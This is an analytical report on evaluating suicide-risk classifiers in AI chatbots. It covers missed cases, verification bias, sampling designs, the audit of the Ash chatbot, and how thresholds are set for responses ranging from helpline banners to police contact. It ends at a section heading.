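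*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from real conversations in public Telegram groups about suicide, instead of written cases. One member wrote "die" and "suicide" after losing a game. A friend's reply made clear that the message was about the game, and experts rated the risk as low. Another member used an innocent-looking slang word for drugs and wrote of wanting to "leave". The experts rated this risk as high because the surrounding messages showed a lasting belief that life was meaningless.

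Wang and colleagues then gave the models only the suspicious message, without the conversation around it. F1 scores fell for 18 of the 21 models whose results they report, though the median change was only about three points. GPT-5's score fell from 72.0 to 69.2, and one model's score rose by more than five points. So context matters less on average than the two examples suggest, although it can be decisive in a particular case.

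The collection probably understates the difficulty. In an analysis of 442 signal words, 37.6% of the high-risk samples contained only implicit signals, so a filter that looked for explicit words would have missed them. But Wang and colleagues found the conversations by searching for 3,508 explicit and implicit signal words and phrases, so they could not have found a suicidal person who used none of them.

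Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. No general test set could contain that code, and a classifier could recognize it only if its input included the earlier explanation.

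### Long conversations and separate sessions

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training could "degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. This is a fault in the chatbot's replies, not in its classifier. The classifier used for blocking sometimes underestimated severity, but OpenAI did not link this to the length of the conversation.

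Even a classifier that reads the whole transcript may miss one worrying sentence surrounded by thousands of words about something else. An operator can measure this by reporting sensitivity separately for short and long conversations.

By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to go wrong. In May 2026 it announced further training and "safety summaries" that carry context from one conversation to another. According to OpenAI, safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. In tests about harm to other people, the gains were 16% and 52%, respectively.

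OpenAI didn't report the rates before these gains. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before, so the earlier system responded unsafely in at least a third of the long test conversations. (If OpenAI instead meant that unsafe responses fell by half, there is no such limit.) A failure rate of at least a third would be much worse than the 5% implied by the October figure. The newer test used different conversations, in which the risk became clear only gradually. A good score on one kind of long conversation evidently doesn't carry over to another.

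OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. This result is reassuring about the general quality of the replies, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because the average preference would hardly change if the system wrongly treated one user in a thousand as suicidal.

### Teenagers and other languages

Teenagers may joke about dying in phrases that an adult would use seriously, and they may adopt new slang faster than an operator can update its training data. Common Sense Media found missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT's version for teenagers. To find out whether age explains this, testers would have to send the same messages from adult accounts, and also typical adult messages.

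Researchers have directly measured how accuracy varies with language. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested a large Arabic language model and an English one on helpline calls. Without extra training, the Arabic model identified 12.8% of the at-risk calls and the English model 38.5%. The Arabic model identified none of the high-risk calls, the most serious category. After fine-tuning on helpline calls, the Arabic model identified 74.4% of the at-risk calls and the English model 76.9%. The Arabic model also identified 66.7% of the high-risk calls.

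A model built for a language can fail badly at this task in that language until it is given examples from the service. The final difference between the two models means very little, because the percentages correspond to 29 and 30 calls out of 39, and 29 out of 39 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 58% to 87%.

Reporting one sensitivity for all users can easily hide failures like these. Suppose 95% of true cases write in English, and the classifier catches 90% of them but only 13% of the others. Its overall sensitivity would be 86%.

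### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated conversations let operators test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. In the VERA-MH study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated the LLMs that played the users. On a 1-to-5 scale, the median rating was 4 for how realistically the LLMs presented a person with mental-health concerns and 3 for how realistically they communicated. The average communication rating was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.2 for Gemini 3. These ratings may be unreliable, since clinicians who know how patients talk in consultations may not know how they write to a chatbot.

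The researchers had also told each simulated user to disclose suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree. The clinicians' ratings matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time, and guessing among the three options would match about a third of the time. The simulated users disclosed too much and too little almost equally often, so an operator couldn't rely on these conversations to find out how a classifier handles people who disclose very little, who are the hardest to detect.

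The simulations also stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words, which is too short to reveal faults that appear after hundreds of messages.

Stamatis and colleagues evaluated Ash using both simulated tests and real conversations. On two of the four published tests, Ash's conversational model and the general-purpose models it was compared with all scored close to 100%, so those tests couldn't show which model was better. In 20,000 real conversations, Ash's separate classifier missed 80 that clinicians confirmed involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These results don't show how much accuracy falls between simulated and real users, because the published tests weren't run on the classifier. To measure that, an operator would have to run the same classifier on both kinds of conversation and have the same clinicians label them.

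### When the chatbot changes

An operator can change its classifier's accuracy without changing the classifier, because what users write depends partly on what the chatbot has just said. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of suicidal users who say explicitly that they are suicidal and 30% of those who only hint at it. If the chatbot asks gentle questions and 70% of suicidal users say so explicitly, sensitivity is 72%. If a new version tends to change the subject and only 40% say so explicitly, sensitivity falls to 54%.

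Chatbots often fail to check properly whether a user is suicidal or unsafe. In the VERA-MH study, the LLM judge found this failure in half of the 90 conversations.

A better chatbot can also make a classifier less accurate. If a new version asks directly, "Are you thinking about ending your life?", many users will answer "yeah, sometimes". That answer would give Ash's classifier almost no information, because its input doesn't include the question. The previous version might have let the user explain at length, in words that the classifier recognized. Users may also start avoiding words that bring up a banner they dislike in the new version.

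Sepsis alerts in hospitals have a similar problem. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the updated model went live, which suggests the effect was small in their study.

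### How an operator can detect a shift

Only recent conversations can reveal a change in the users. Rerunning the original test on an unchanged classifier will give the same score, however differently users now write. The old test set is still useful for checking a new classifier.

One approach is to compare accuracy across groups. Wong and colleagues compared their model's AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the AUROC closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. A chatbot operator may not know a user's ethnicity or real age, but it can usually group conversations by language, length and chatbot version.

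Operators can also monitor the flag rate, the share of conversations that the classifier flags. This takes very little effort, and a sudden jump on the day of a release is a good reason to investigate. The flag rate is even more informative if the operator gives the new version to a random half of users and keeps the old one for the rest. Both halves then experience the same holidays and news events, so a difference in their flag rates probably comes from the version.

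A steady flag rate, however, proves little. The table shows three months on an imaginary service with a million conversations a month.

| Month | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 0.2% | 45% | 90% |
| April | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 25% | 50% |
| May | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 0.2% | 45% | 45% |

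In April, new slang hides 400 true cases that the classifier would have caught in March, while a popular horror game produces 400 extra false alarms, so the flag rate stays at 0.2%. Reviewers who checked a sample of flagged conversations would notice the change because the PPV falls to 25%. The number of missed cases rises from 100 in March to 1,100 in May, but reviewers would not notice because the flag rate and the PPV are the same in both months.

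Flag rates are also comparable only if the counting rule stays the same. Stamatis and colleagues ran their LLM judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025 they counted any conversation that it flagged at least once, which gave 576 out of 10,000. In December they required at least three flags and got 224. Most of the apparent drop comes from the new rule, under which the September figure would have been 258. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

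To find out whether sensitivity has changed, an operator needs newly labelled conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag, after every major change to the chatbot, the classifier or the group of users. Reviewers would need about 200 true cases from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding 200 true cases by random sampling would mean reviewing about 133,000 users, and the operator would have to do this separately for each language it wanted to check.

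## Measuring missed cases in a running service

Missed cases are the hardest errors for an operator to measure, because reviewers normally read only the conversations that the classifier flagged. Those reviews reveal false alarms, but missed cases stay among millions of conversations that nobody reads, and the operator may learn of one only if the user complains or a family sues.

The simplest way to measure missed cases is to review a random sample of users, flagged or not. At a base rate of 0.15%, finding 200 true cases would mean reviewing about 133,000 users. At five minutes per user, this would take one clinician about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If the classifier had caught 90% of the 200 cases, the operator would know its sensitivity to within about four percentage points.

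OpenAI says that because such conversations are rare, it also tests its models on difficult ones chosen in advance. Tests like these can show which kinds of conversation a system handles badly, but not how many real users it misses.

### Verification bias

If reviewers check mostly flagged conversations and calculate sensitivity only from the ones they checked, the result will be too high, because most of the missed cases are in conversations they didn't read. Statisticians call this verification bias.

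Medical researchers have the same problem. Patients with a positive exercise stress test usually go on to have angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that settles the diagnosis, while patients with a negative one usually don't. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found this verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

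Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

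The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. Five cancers in 40 biopsies is one in eight, which suggests 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans probably have cancer. The correction lowers sensitivity to 67 / 117, or 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

This correction works only if the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If doctors had ordered those biopsies because of worrying symptoms, there would be fewer than 50 cancers among the 400. Similarly, an operator that reads unflagged conversations only after a complaint can't scale up what it finds to all unflagged conversations.

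The corrected figure also depends heavily on the results of a few people. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and none of the examined participants who had tested negative had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

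In a study of heart scans, doctors found 32 missed cases, which gave a sensitivity of 65%. The sensitivity would have risen only to 68% if they had found 25, and fallen only to 62% if they had found 40.

### When reviewers find no missed cases

An operator might have clinicians read 1,000 unflagged conversations and report that they found no true cases. That doesn't mean there are none in the rest. If a share p of the unflagged conversations are true cases, the chance of finding none in n is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

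(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately 3/n when n is large. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%.

For the 1,000 unflagged conversations, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases is 0.3%. If the service has 990,000 unflagged conversations, up to 2,970 of them could be missed cases. A classifier that had correctly flagged 6,000 conversations could then have a sensitivity as low as 67%.

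The rule is too pessimistic for very small samples, where the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small trials of new treatments and warn researchers against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad reaction. After six patients without one, the true rate could still be 39%. (The rule of three would give 50%.)

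### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

In two-phase sampling, the classifier first divides conversations into flagged and unflagged groups. Reviewers then read a random sample from each group, and researchers scale up the results to the whole group. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. In that version, reviewers read every record the algorithm selected and a random sample of the others. An operator with too many flagged conversations to read can sample those as well.

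Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and its classifier flags 10,000 of them.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 990 |

Reviewers judge 300 of the 500 sampled flagged conversations to be true cases, or 60%, which implies 6,000 true cases among all 10,000 flagged conversations. They find five true cases in the sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, or one in a thousand, which implies 990 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 6,000 / 6,990, or 86%. Using only the 305 true cases that reviewers found, without adjusting for the sampling, would give 300 / 305, or 98%.

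The 86% sensitivity estimate is very uncertain. Finding five true cases in 5,000 conversations is compatible with an actual rate of about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the classifier could have missed about 320 to 2,300 cases. That uncertainty alone means the sensitivity could be from about 72% to 95%.

Two-phase sampling does little to narrow this range for sensitivity. If the reviewers had instead read 5,500 conversations chosen at random, they would have found about 38 true cases, including about five that the classifier missed, and the range would have been almost the same. Sampling flagged conversations separately does improve the estimate of the PPV, because reviewers read 500 flagged conversations instead of about 55.

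The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends mainly on how many missed cases the reviewers find. In the next table, only that number changes, and everything else in the example stays the same, including the estimate of 86%.

| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Missed cases found | 95% range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 52% to nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 72% to 95% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 81% to 90% |
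| 96,000 | 96 | 83% to 88% |

The last row matches a target from *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023), which discusses how social media platforms should report the accuracy of their moderation under European law. The target is to estimate the share of harmful posts among those left online to within 20% of its true value. When missed cases are rare, reviewers have to find about 96 of them to meet this target, and the rarer they are, the more conversations reviewers must read.

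Operators can review fewer conversations if they use the classifier's scores to choose which ones to read, since missed cases are probably more common just below the threshold than near zero. Suppose 800 of the 990 missed cases are among the 40,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 1,500 of these and 3,500 of the other 950,000, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases is about 270, compared with about 440 for a random sample of the same size from all unflagged conversations. A random sample would have to be more than two and a half times as large to do as well.

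Wei and colleagues tested this approach on 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had already labelled for toxicity. Their crude keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only 33% of the toxic comments. They then used a language model to sort the comments the filter had let through into groups by how toxic they seemed, and sampled from each group. With the best settings, this halved the number of labels needed to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed. A poor sorting model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people judge every sampled comment.

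The savings depend on the scores being informative. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, directing reviewers to the riskier groups helped when the missed cases were concentrated there and did little when the risk scores were weak. They recommend a pilot sample to find out which applies. The scores won't help reviewers find a suicidal user who writes only about a tax return. In the example, reviewers would expect to find fewer than one true case among the 3,500 low-scoring conversations they read. If they found none, the low-scoring group could still contain about 800 true cases.

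Tang and colleagues tried their method on an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer among 3,336 patients. Reviewers read between 125 and 175 negative records for each outcome. A sample that small would be nearly useless for a chatbot, because even if reviewers found no true cases in 150 unflagged conversations, nearly 20,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations could still be missed cases.

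The method also assumes that the reviewers are always right. A reviewer who wrongly labels one harmless conversation in a thousand as a true case seems very reliable, but would produce about five false cases in the 5,000 unflagged conversations, as many as the example's reviewers found in total. Because there are so few apparent missed cases, operators can have two more clinicians check each one. They can't do much about true cases that reviewers label harmless without having several people read all 5,000 conversations.

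### The audit of Ash

The most detailed published search for missed cases in a running chatbot is the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues. Ash has two layers of protection. Its conversational model, which its developers trained on psychotherapy data, is supposed to offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier triggers the banner. When the classifier confirms a risk, it also puts Ash into a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, with closer monitoring of the replies.

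The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December 2025. An LLM judge, which they had adjusted to match psychologists' ratings, read each conversation four times and decided each time whether to flag it for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as flagged if the judge flagged it at least once in the September sample, or at least three times in the December sample. Two psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

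| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's flags required | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from either layer | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, the conversational model had given the user crisis resources, such as the 988 lifeline number. The other three were end-to-end failures, and all involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, Ash helped the user resist an urge to self-harm, also without giving a number, and the user left a comment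 thanking Ash for the help.

Stamatis and colleagues had defined a failure as a confirmed case in which the user got no crisis resources, and all three of these cases fit that definition. The researchers call them edge cases rather than true failures, which is a fair description of how much harm the cases probably did, especially the third.

A blinded review of 600 randomly chosen conversations found six true cases, none of which was an end-to-end failure. Unlike the main audit, this review didn't depend on the judge to find the cases.

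### Ash's failure rate

The audit reports three end-to-end failures, which is 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Both denominators include many conversations in which the user wasn't at risk. The psychologists rejected 264 of the 344 conversations they read. Excluding those 264 gives three failures in 536, or 0.56%, but this still assumes that all 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were true cases.

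Stamatis and colleagues also conclude that Ash failed far more often on published tests than in real use. In one of those tests, the conversational model gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10% when the user added that the request was for a presentation. These figures aren't comparable with the audit's 0.015%, because all of those prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, while only about 1% of the real conversations in the random sample did. The figures also measure different failures, harmful answers in the test and missing crisis resources in the audit.

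The random sample has a similar problem with its denominator. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations gives an upper limit of 0.50% on the share of *all* conversations that are failures. If 1% of conversations are true cases, a system could fail in half of them without exceeding that limit. At that 1% rate, the sample would contain only about six true cases for estimating how often Ash fails a user at risk. With no failures among six, the failure rate among true cases could still be as high as about 39% (a one-sided 95% limit).

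The true rate is probably much lower than that, because the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed. But the LLM judge found those 80 cases, and a case that one LLM can recognize from the transcript is probably easier for another to recognize. Ash may do worse on the cases that the judge overlooked.

The LLM judge's instructions could have made it miss some cases. They called false positives "deeply harmful" and told the judge to usually treat a user's denial of intent as strong evidence against flagging. They also stated that the session "was NOT flagged by the SI [suicidal ideation] detection system", which an LLM might reasonably take as a sign that the conversation was safe. But the judge read every sampled conversation, including hundreds that the system had flagged, and elsewhere the same instructions state that the conversation may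 or may not have been flagged.

The absence of failures in December isn't evidence of improvement either, because under the stricter rule the psychologists never saw conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. A conversation whose only sign of risk is "SH" could easily be one of them.

### The sensitivity of Ash's classifier

Stamatis and colleagues designed the audit to measure failures of the whole system, and it provides only rough limits on the classifier's own sensitivity. In the pool the judge flagged, the classifier caught at most 456 true cases and missed 80, so its sensitivity there was at most 456 / 536, or about 85%. No clinician confirmed the 456, so the sensitivity could have been considerably lower. If only half of them were true cases, it would be 228 / 308, or 74%.

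The researchers used different reference standards for the two groups. A flagged conversation could count as a case because an LLM judge agreed with the classifier, but an unflagged one counted only if psychologists confirmed it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification. Its example is a lung-scan study in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans got the definitive test. The effect depends on how good each standard is. In the Ash audit, this would make the classifier look better if the judge often called harmless conversations risky. The psychologists did reject about three-quarters of the judge's flags that they reviewed.

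The random sample suggests that the classifier's sensitivity is lower than 85%. Six true cases in 600 conversations implies about 200 in all 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of them, it caught at most 120, or 60%. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only six cases. At the upper end of the 95% range, there would be about 430 true cases, and sensitivity would be at most about 81%.

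The two parts of the audit are also hard to reconcile. If all 536 conversations were true cases, a random sample of 600 should have contained about 16, and a sample with six or fewer would be very unlikely. Either many of the 456 weren't true cases, or the reviewers of the random sample used a stricter definition. Having psychologists read a random 100 of the 456 would have largely settled this.

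### What the audit supports

Several of the researchers, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company also supported the research of Matteo Malgaroli, one of the university-based authors. The researchers chose the definitions, the judge's instructions and the review rules, but they published the judge's instructions and the numbers at each step, so outsiders can check their claims.

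The audit covered only users who had agreed to let researchers use their conversations. If those who declined are more guarded when they write about suicide, the classifier would miss a larger share of cases among all of Ash's users than it did in the audit. The results also may not hold for a general-purpose chatbot, because people come to Ash to talk about their mental health.

The researchers describe the 0.38% as a lower bound, because clinicians read only a selected subset of the conversations. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, repeated that warning in *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a column about an early version of the audit. He still found the data "reassuring" and compared them with ordinary care. By his account, about half of all suicides are among patients already being treated for a mental disorder, and most people who die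 by suicide had denied suicidal intent when asked. But he described all of the judge's 800 flagged conversations as high risk, although the psychologists had read fewer than half of them and rejected most of those they read.

The audit's best evidence supports using two layers. Stamatis and colleagues argue that every safeguard has its own failure rate, so a chatbot needs both a model that responds well to risk and an independent classifier. For example, when a user mentions a past suicide attempt, the classifier can display a banner while the conversation stays on its subject. If the classifier catches only 60% of true cases and the conversational model gives crisis resources in 96% of the rest, more than 98% of users at risk get them. The 96% may overstate how often the model gives resources in cases that nobody found, but the model clearly helped many users whom the classifier had missed.

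A larger random sample could establish how many at-risk users get no crisis resources from either layer. To show with 95% confidence that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of true cases, clinicians would have to find at least 59 true cases with no failures among them. At one true case per 100 conversations, they would need to read about 5,900 randomly chosen conversations, roughly ten times as many as in the blinded review.

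## What happens after a flag: choosing a threshold and showing benefit

The audit of Ash checked whether users at risk got a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. It couldn't check whether the resource helped them, and some flags lead to much more than a helpline number. How sure an operator should be before acting depends on how the action affects both people at risk and people flagged by mistake.

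### From a banner to the police

Partnership on AI (2026) describes chatbot products' responses to risk as "often opaque", but the published ones can be roughly ordered by how intrusive they are. The mildest is a helpline banner, which is roughly what the referral duties in state laws call for. On Claude.ai, the helpline details come from ThroughLine, a company that specializes in online crisis support, according to Anthropic. The banner may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for coping when suicidal thoughts come up. Inflection AI's chatbot, Pi, also directs users to local services through ThroughLine, according to the company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*.

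An operator can also change the reply. By October 2025, OpenAI was routing parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The switch is temporary and applies message by message, and ChatGPT will name the active model if asked, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. Pi goes further by interrupting conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm.

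Human review is more intrusive because a stranger reads the conversation. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. The person the user nominated then gets a short notice that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, without a transcript. That person must be an adult who accepted the role beforehand, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts get alerts by email, text message and phone notification unless they have opted out.

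It is less clear whether OpenAI contacts the police. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might refer cases where a user posed an imminent threat to someone else. When it launched parental controls the next month, it was working on ways to contact the police or emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Its May 2026 description of Trusted Contact doesn't include contacting the police.

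| Action | Example | Who learns of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Claude.ai, ChatGPT, Pi | Only the user |
| A more careful model or reply | ChatGPT, Ash | Perhaps not even the user |
| Human review | ChatGPT | The operator's staff |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | ChatGPT | Someone close to the user |
| Call to the police | Under development at OpenAI in late 2025 | The police, and perhaps family and neighbors |

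### When a flag justifies an action

Let p be the probability that a flagged user is a true case. If the user is a true case, the action does an amount of good B. If not, it does an amount of harm C. The expected value of acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the rule that an operator should act when

p > C / (C + B)

An operator might decide that reaching one person at risk with a banner is worth bothering 200 others who don't need it. C/B is then 1/200, so the operator should show the banner whenever p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A police visit can frighten people, expose them to their neighbors or end in an involuntary hospital stay. If the visit's benefit to a true case is only four times its harm to anybody else, p has to be above 1/5, or 20%, to justify sending the police. Both ratios are illustrative value judgements, and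 another operator could reasonably choose different ones.

The classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity had a PPV of 2.8% when 0.15% of users were true cases. By these ratios, its flags would justify a banner but fall far short of justifying a police visit. To raise the probability that a user is a true case from 0.15% to 20%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 166. At 95% sensitivity, that requires a specificity of about 99.4%.

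B is the difference the action makes, so it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that its classifier missed. If a chatbot usually offers the number itself, a banner with the same number adds less. If the banner's benefit falls from 200 times its harm to 20 times, the threshold probability rises to 4.8%, and the flags with a PPV of 2.8% no longer justify showing the banner. B could be negative for some actions. If police visits leave suicidal people worse off on average, no level of accuracy would justify sending them.

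The rule applies to each user's own probability of being a true case, and it is also easy to use the wrong number. A classifier's score is a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated for the users it is applied to. A PPV that combines explicit and vague messages can mislead too. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 users, of whom 200 wrote explicit plans and each have an 84% chance of being true cases, while the other 800 wrote something vague and each have a 4% chance. The PPV is exactly 20%, but sending the police to all 1,000 would mean 800 visits to people whose own probability is far below the 20% required.

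One classifier can therefore need several thresholds, a low one for the banner and higher ones for more intrusive actions. Human review can raise the probability that a flagged user is at risk before the operator acts. If reviewers recognize 90% of true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others, then of 1,000 flagged users with a PPV of 2.8%, they would confirm about 25 true cases and 49 false ones. A confirmed user would then have a 34% probability of being at risk, which is enough for the hypothetical police visit. But reviewers would also have read the conversations of 972 people who weren't at risk, so review is an action with its own C.

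The size of the review team also matters. Fifty reviewers who each read ten conversations an hour could read 20,000 in a working week. In the earlier example, ChatGPT's 800 million users produced about 41 million flags a week. OpenAI reviews Trusted Contact cases only for adults who have set the feature up, which greatly reduces the number to review. Even so, an operator that promises fast human review may have to set its threshold by how many conversations its staff can read, and users at moderate risk would fall below it.

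### Comparing classifiers by net benefit

Decision-curve analysis applies the same reasoning to a whole classifier. It measures net benefit, which is the number of true cases flagged minus the number of false flags, with each false flag weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true one. For N users,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × (C / B)

Statisticians usually write the weight C / B as t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold probability C / (C + B).

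The next table compares two imaginary classifiers on 100,000 users, of whom 150 are true cases. Classifier A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%. Classifier B catches only 60% of true cases but has a specificity of 99.9%. The table shows net benefit per 100,000 users, using the same ratios of 1 to 200 and 1 to 4.

| Policy | Banner | Police visit |
|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 |
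| Act on everybody | −349 | −24,813 |
| Act on classifier A's flags | 118 | −1,106 |
| Act on classifier B's flags | 90 | 65 |

A net benefit of 118 is as good as reaching 118 users at risk with no false flags. Classifier A is better for the banner because it reaches more users at risk and its 4,993 false flags do little harm. For police visits, those false flags make A much worse than doing nothing, while classifier B is still useful. An operator could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

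People disagree about C and B, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. Classifier A has the higher net benefit at thresholds below about 1%, and classifier B has the higher net benefit above that. An operator unsure whether a banner's ratio is 1 to 150 or 1 to 300 would choose A either way, because both ratios put the threshold below 1%. Each classifier's net benefit reaches zero where the threshold equals its PPV, which is 2.8% for A and 47% for B.

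On a service for people in distress, where 2% of users are true cases, showing everyone the helpline number has a net benefit of 1,510 per 100,000 users, while classifier A would have 1,876. The right comparison for a classifier on such a service is a permanent helpline link, which works without detecting risk or reading anyone's messages.

Net benefit takes B as given. A decision curve can show which classifier is preferable if banners help, but not whether they help.

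### The dispute over low PPV

The main objection to suicide prediction is that most of its flags are wrong. For example, the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues pooled had a PPV of 6% for suicide. Seyedsalehi and Fazel think the acceptable PPV depends on the response to a flag, and they cite economic studies that tried to calculate what PPV would be acceptable.

One of those studies modelled primary care in the United States. It found that a prediction model with 95% specificity would be cost-effective for targeting safety planning and telephone calls if its PPV was at least 0.8% for suicide attempts or 0.07% for suicide deaths. For cognitive–behavioral therapy, which takes more of a therapist's time, the PPV would have to be at least 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths. Another study, of patients with severe mental illness in England, used a tool that Fazel had helped develop. The study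 estimated that directing extra care to patients with a predicted suicide risk of at least 1% would save some money and slightly improve health.

A PPV of 0.07% means flagging about 1,400 people for each one who would die by suicide. Existing algorithms may already be that good. With a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, as in Spittal and colleagues' cohort studies of suicide, a flag raises a yearly risk of 0.01% to about 0.09%. So an algorithm that is too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment could be accurate enough to decide who gets a phone call. (Spittal and colleagues' estimates come mostly from clinical populations, and accuracy might be lower in primary care.)

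The economic argument is weak, though, in that it has to assume how much the phone calls lower risk for the people an algorithm selects. If the calls worked half as well as assumed, the required PPV would roughly double to 0.14%, and the algorithm with a PPV of 0.09% would fail. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that prediction models are useful only when linked to effective interventions, and that showing that they are useful ultimately requires prospective studies, ideally trials that randomize whole clinics. They also concede that many false positives could cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to warnings.

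Their reply is right that a low PPV doesn't by itself rule out using a tool. But it doesn't justify a chatbot's banner, because none of these thresholds applies to one. A banner costs almost nothing to display, which lowers the PPV it needs, but it may also do much less than a series of calls from a health worker. An operator also can't compare its classifier's PPV directly with the 0.8%, because the 0.8% refers to later suicide attempts and the classifier's PPV refers to signs of risk in the current conversation. About 4% of the patients who said they had thoughts of death or self-harm "nearly every day" on item 9 of the PHQ-9 attempted suicide within a year. If 4% of the users a classifier flagged correctly did so too, it would need a PPV of about 20% for current risk to reach 0.8% for attempts, ignoring attempts by users it flagged wrongly.

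### What false flags do to people

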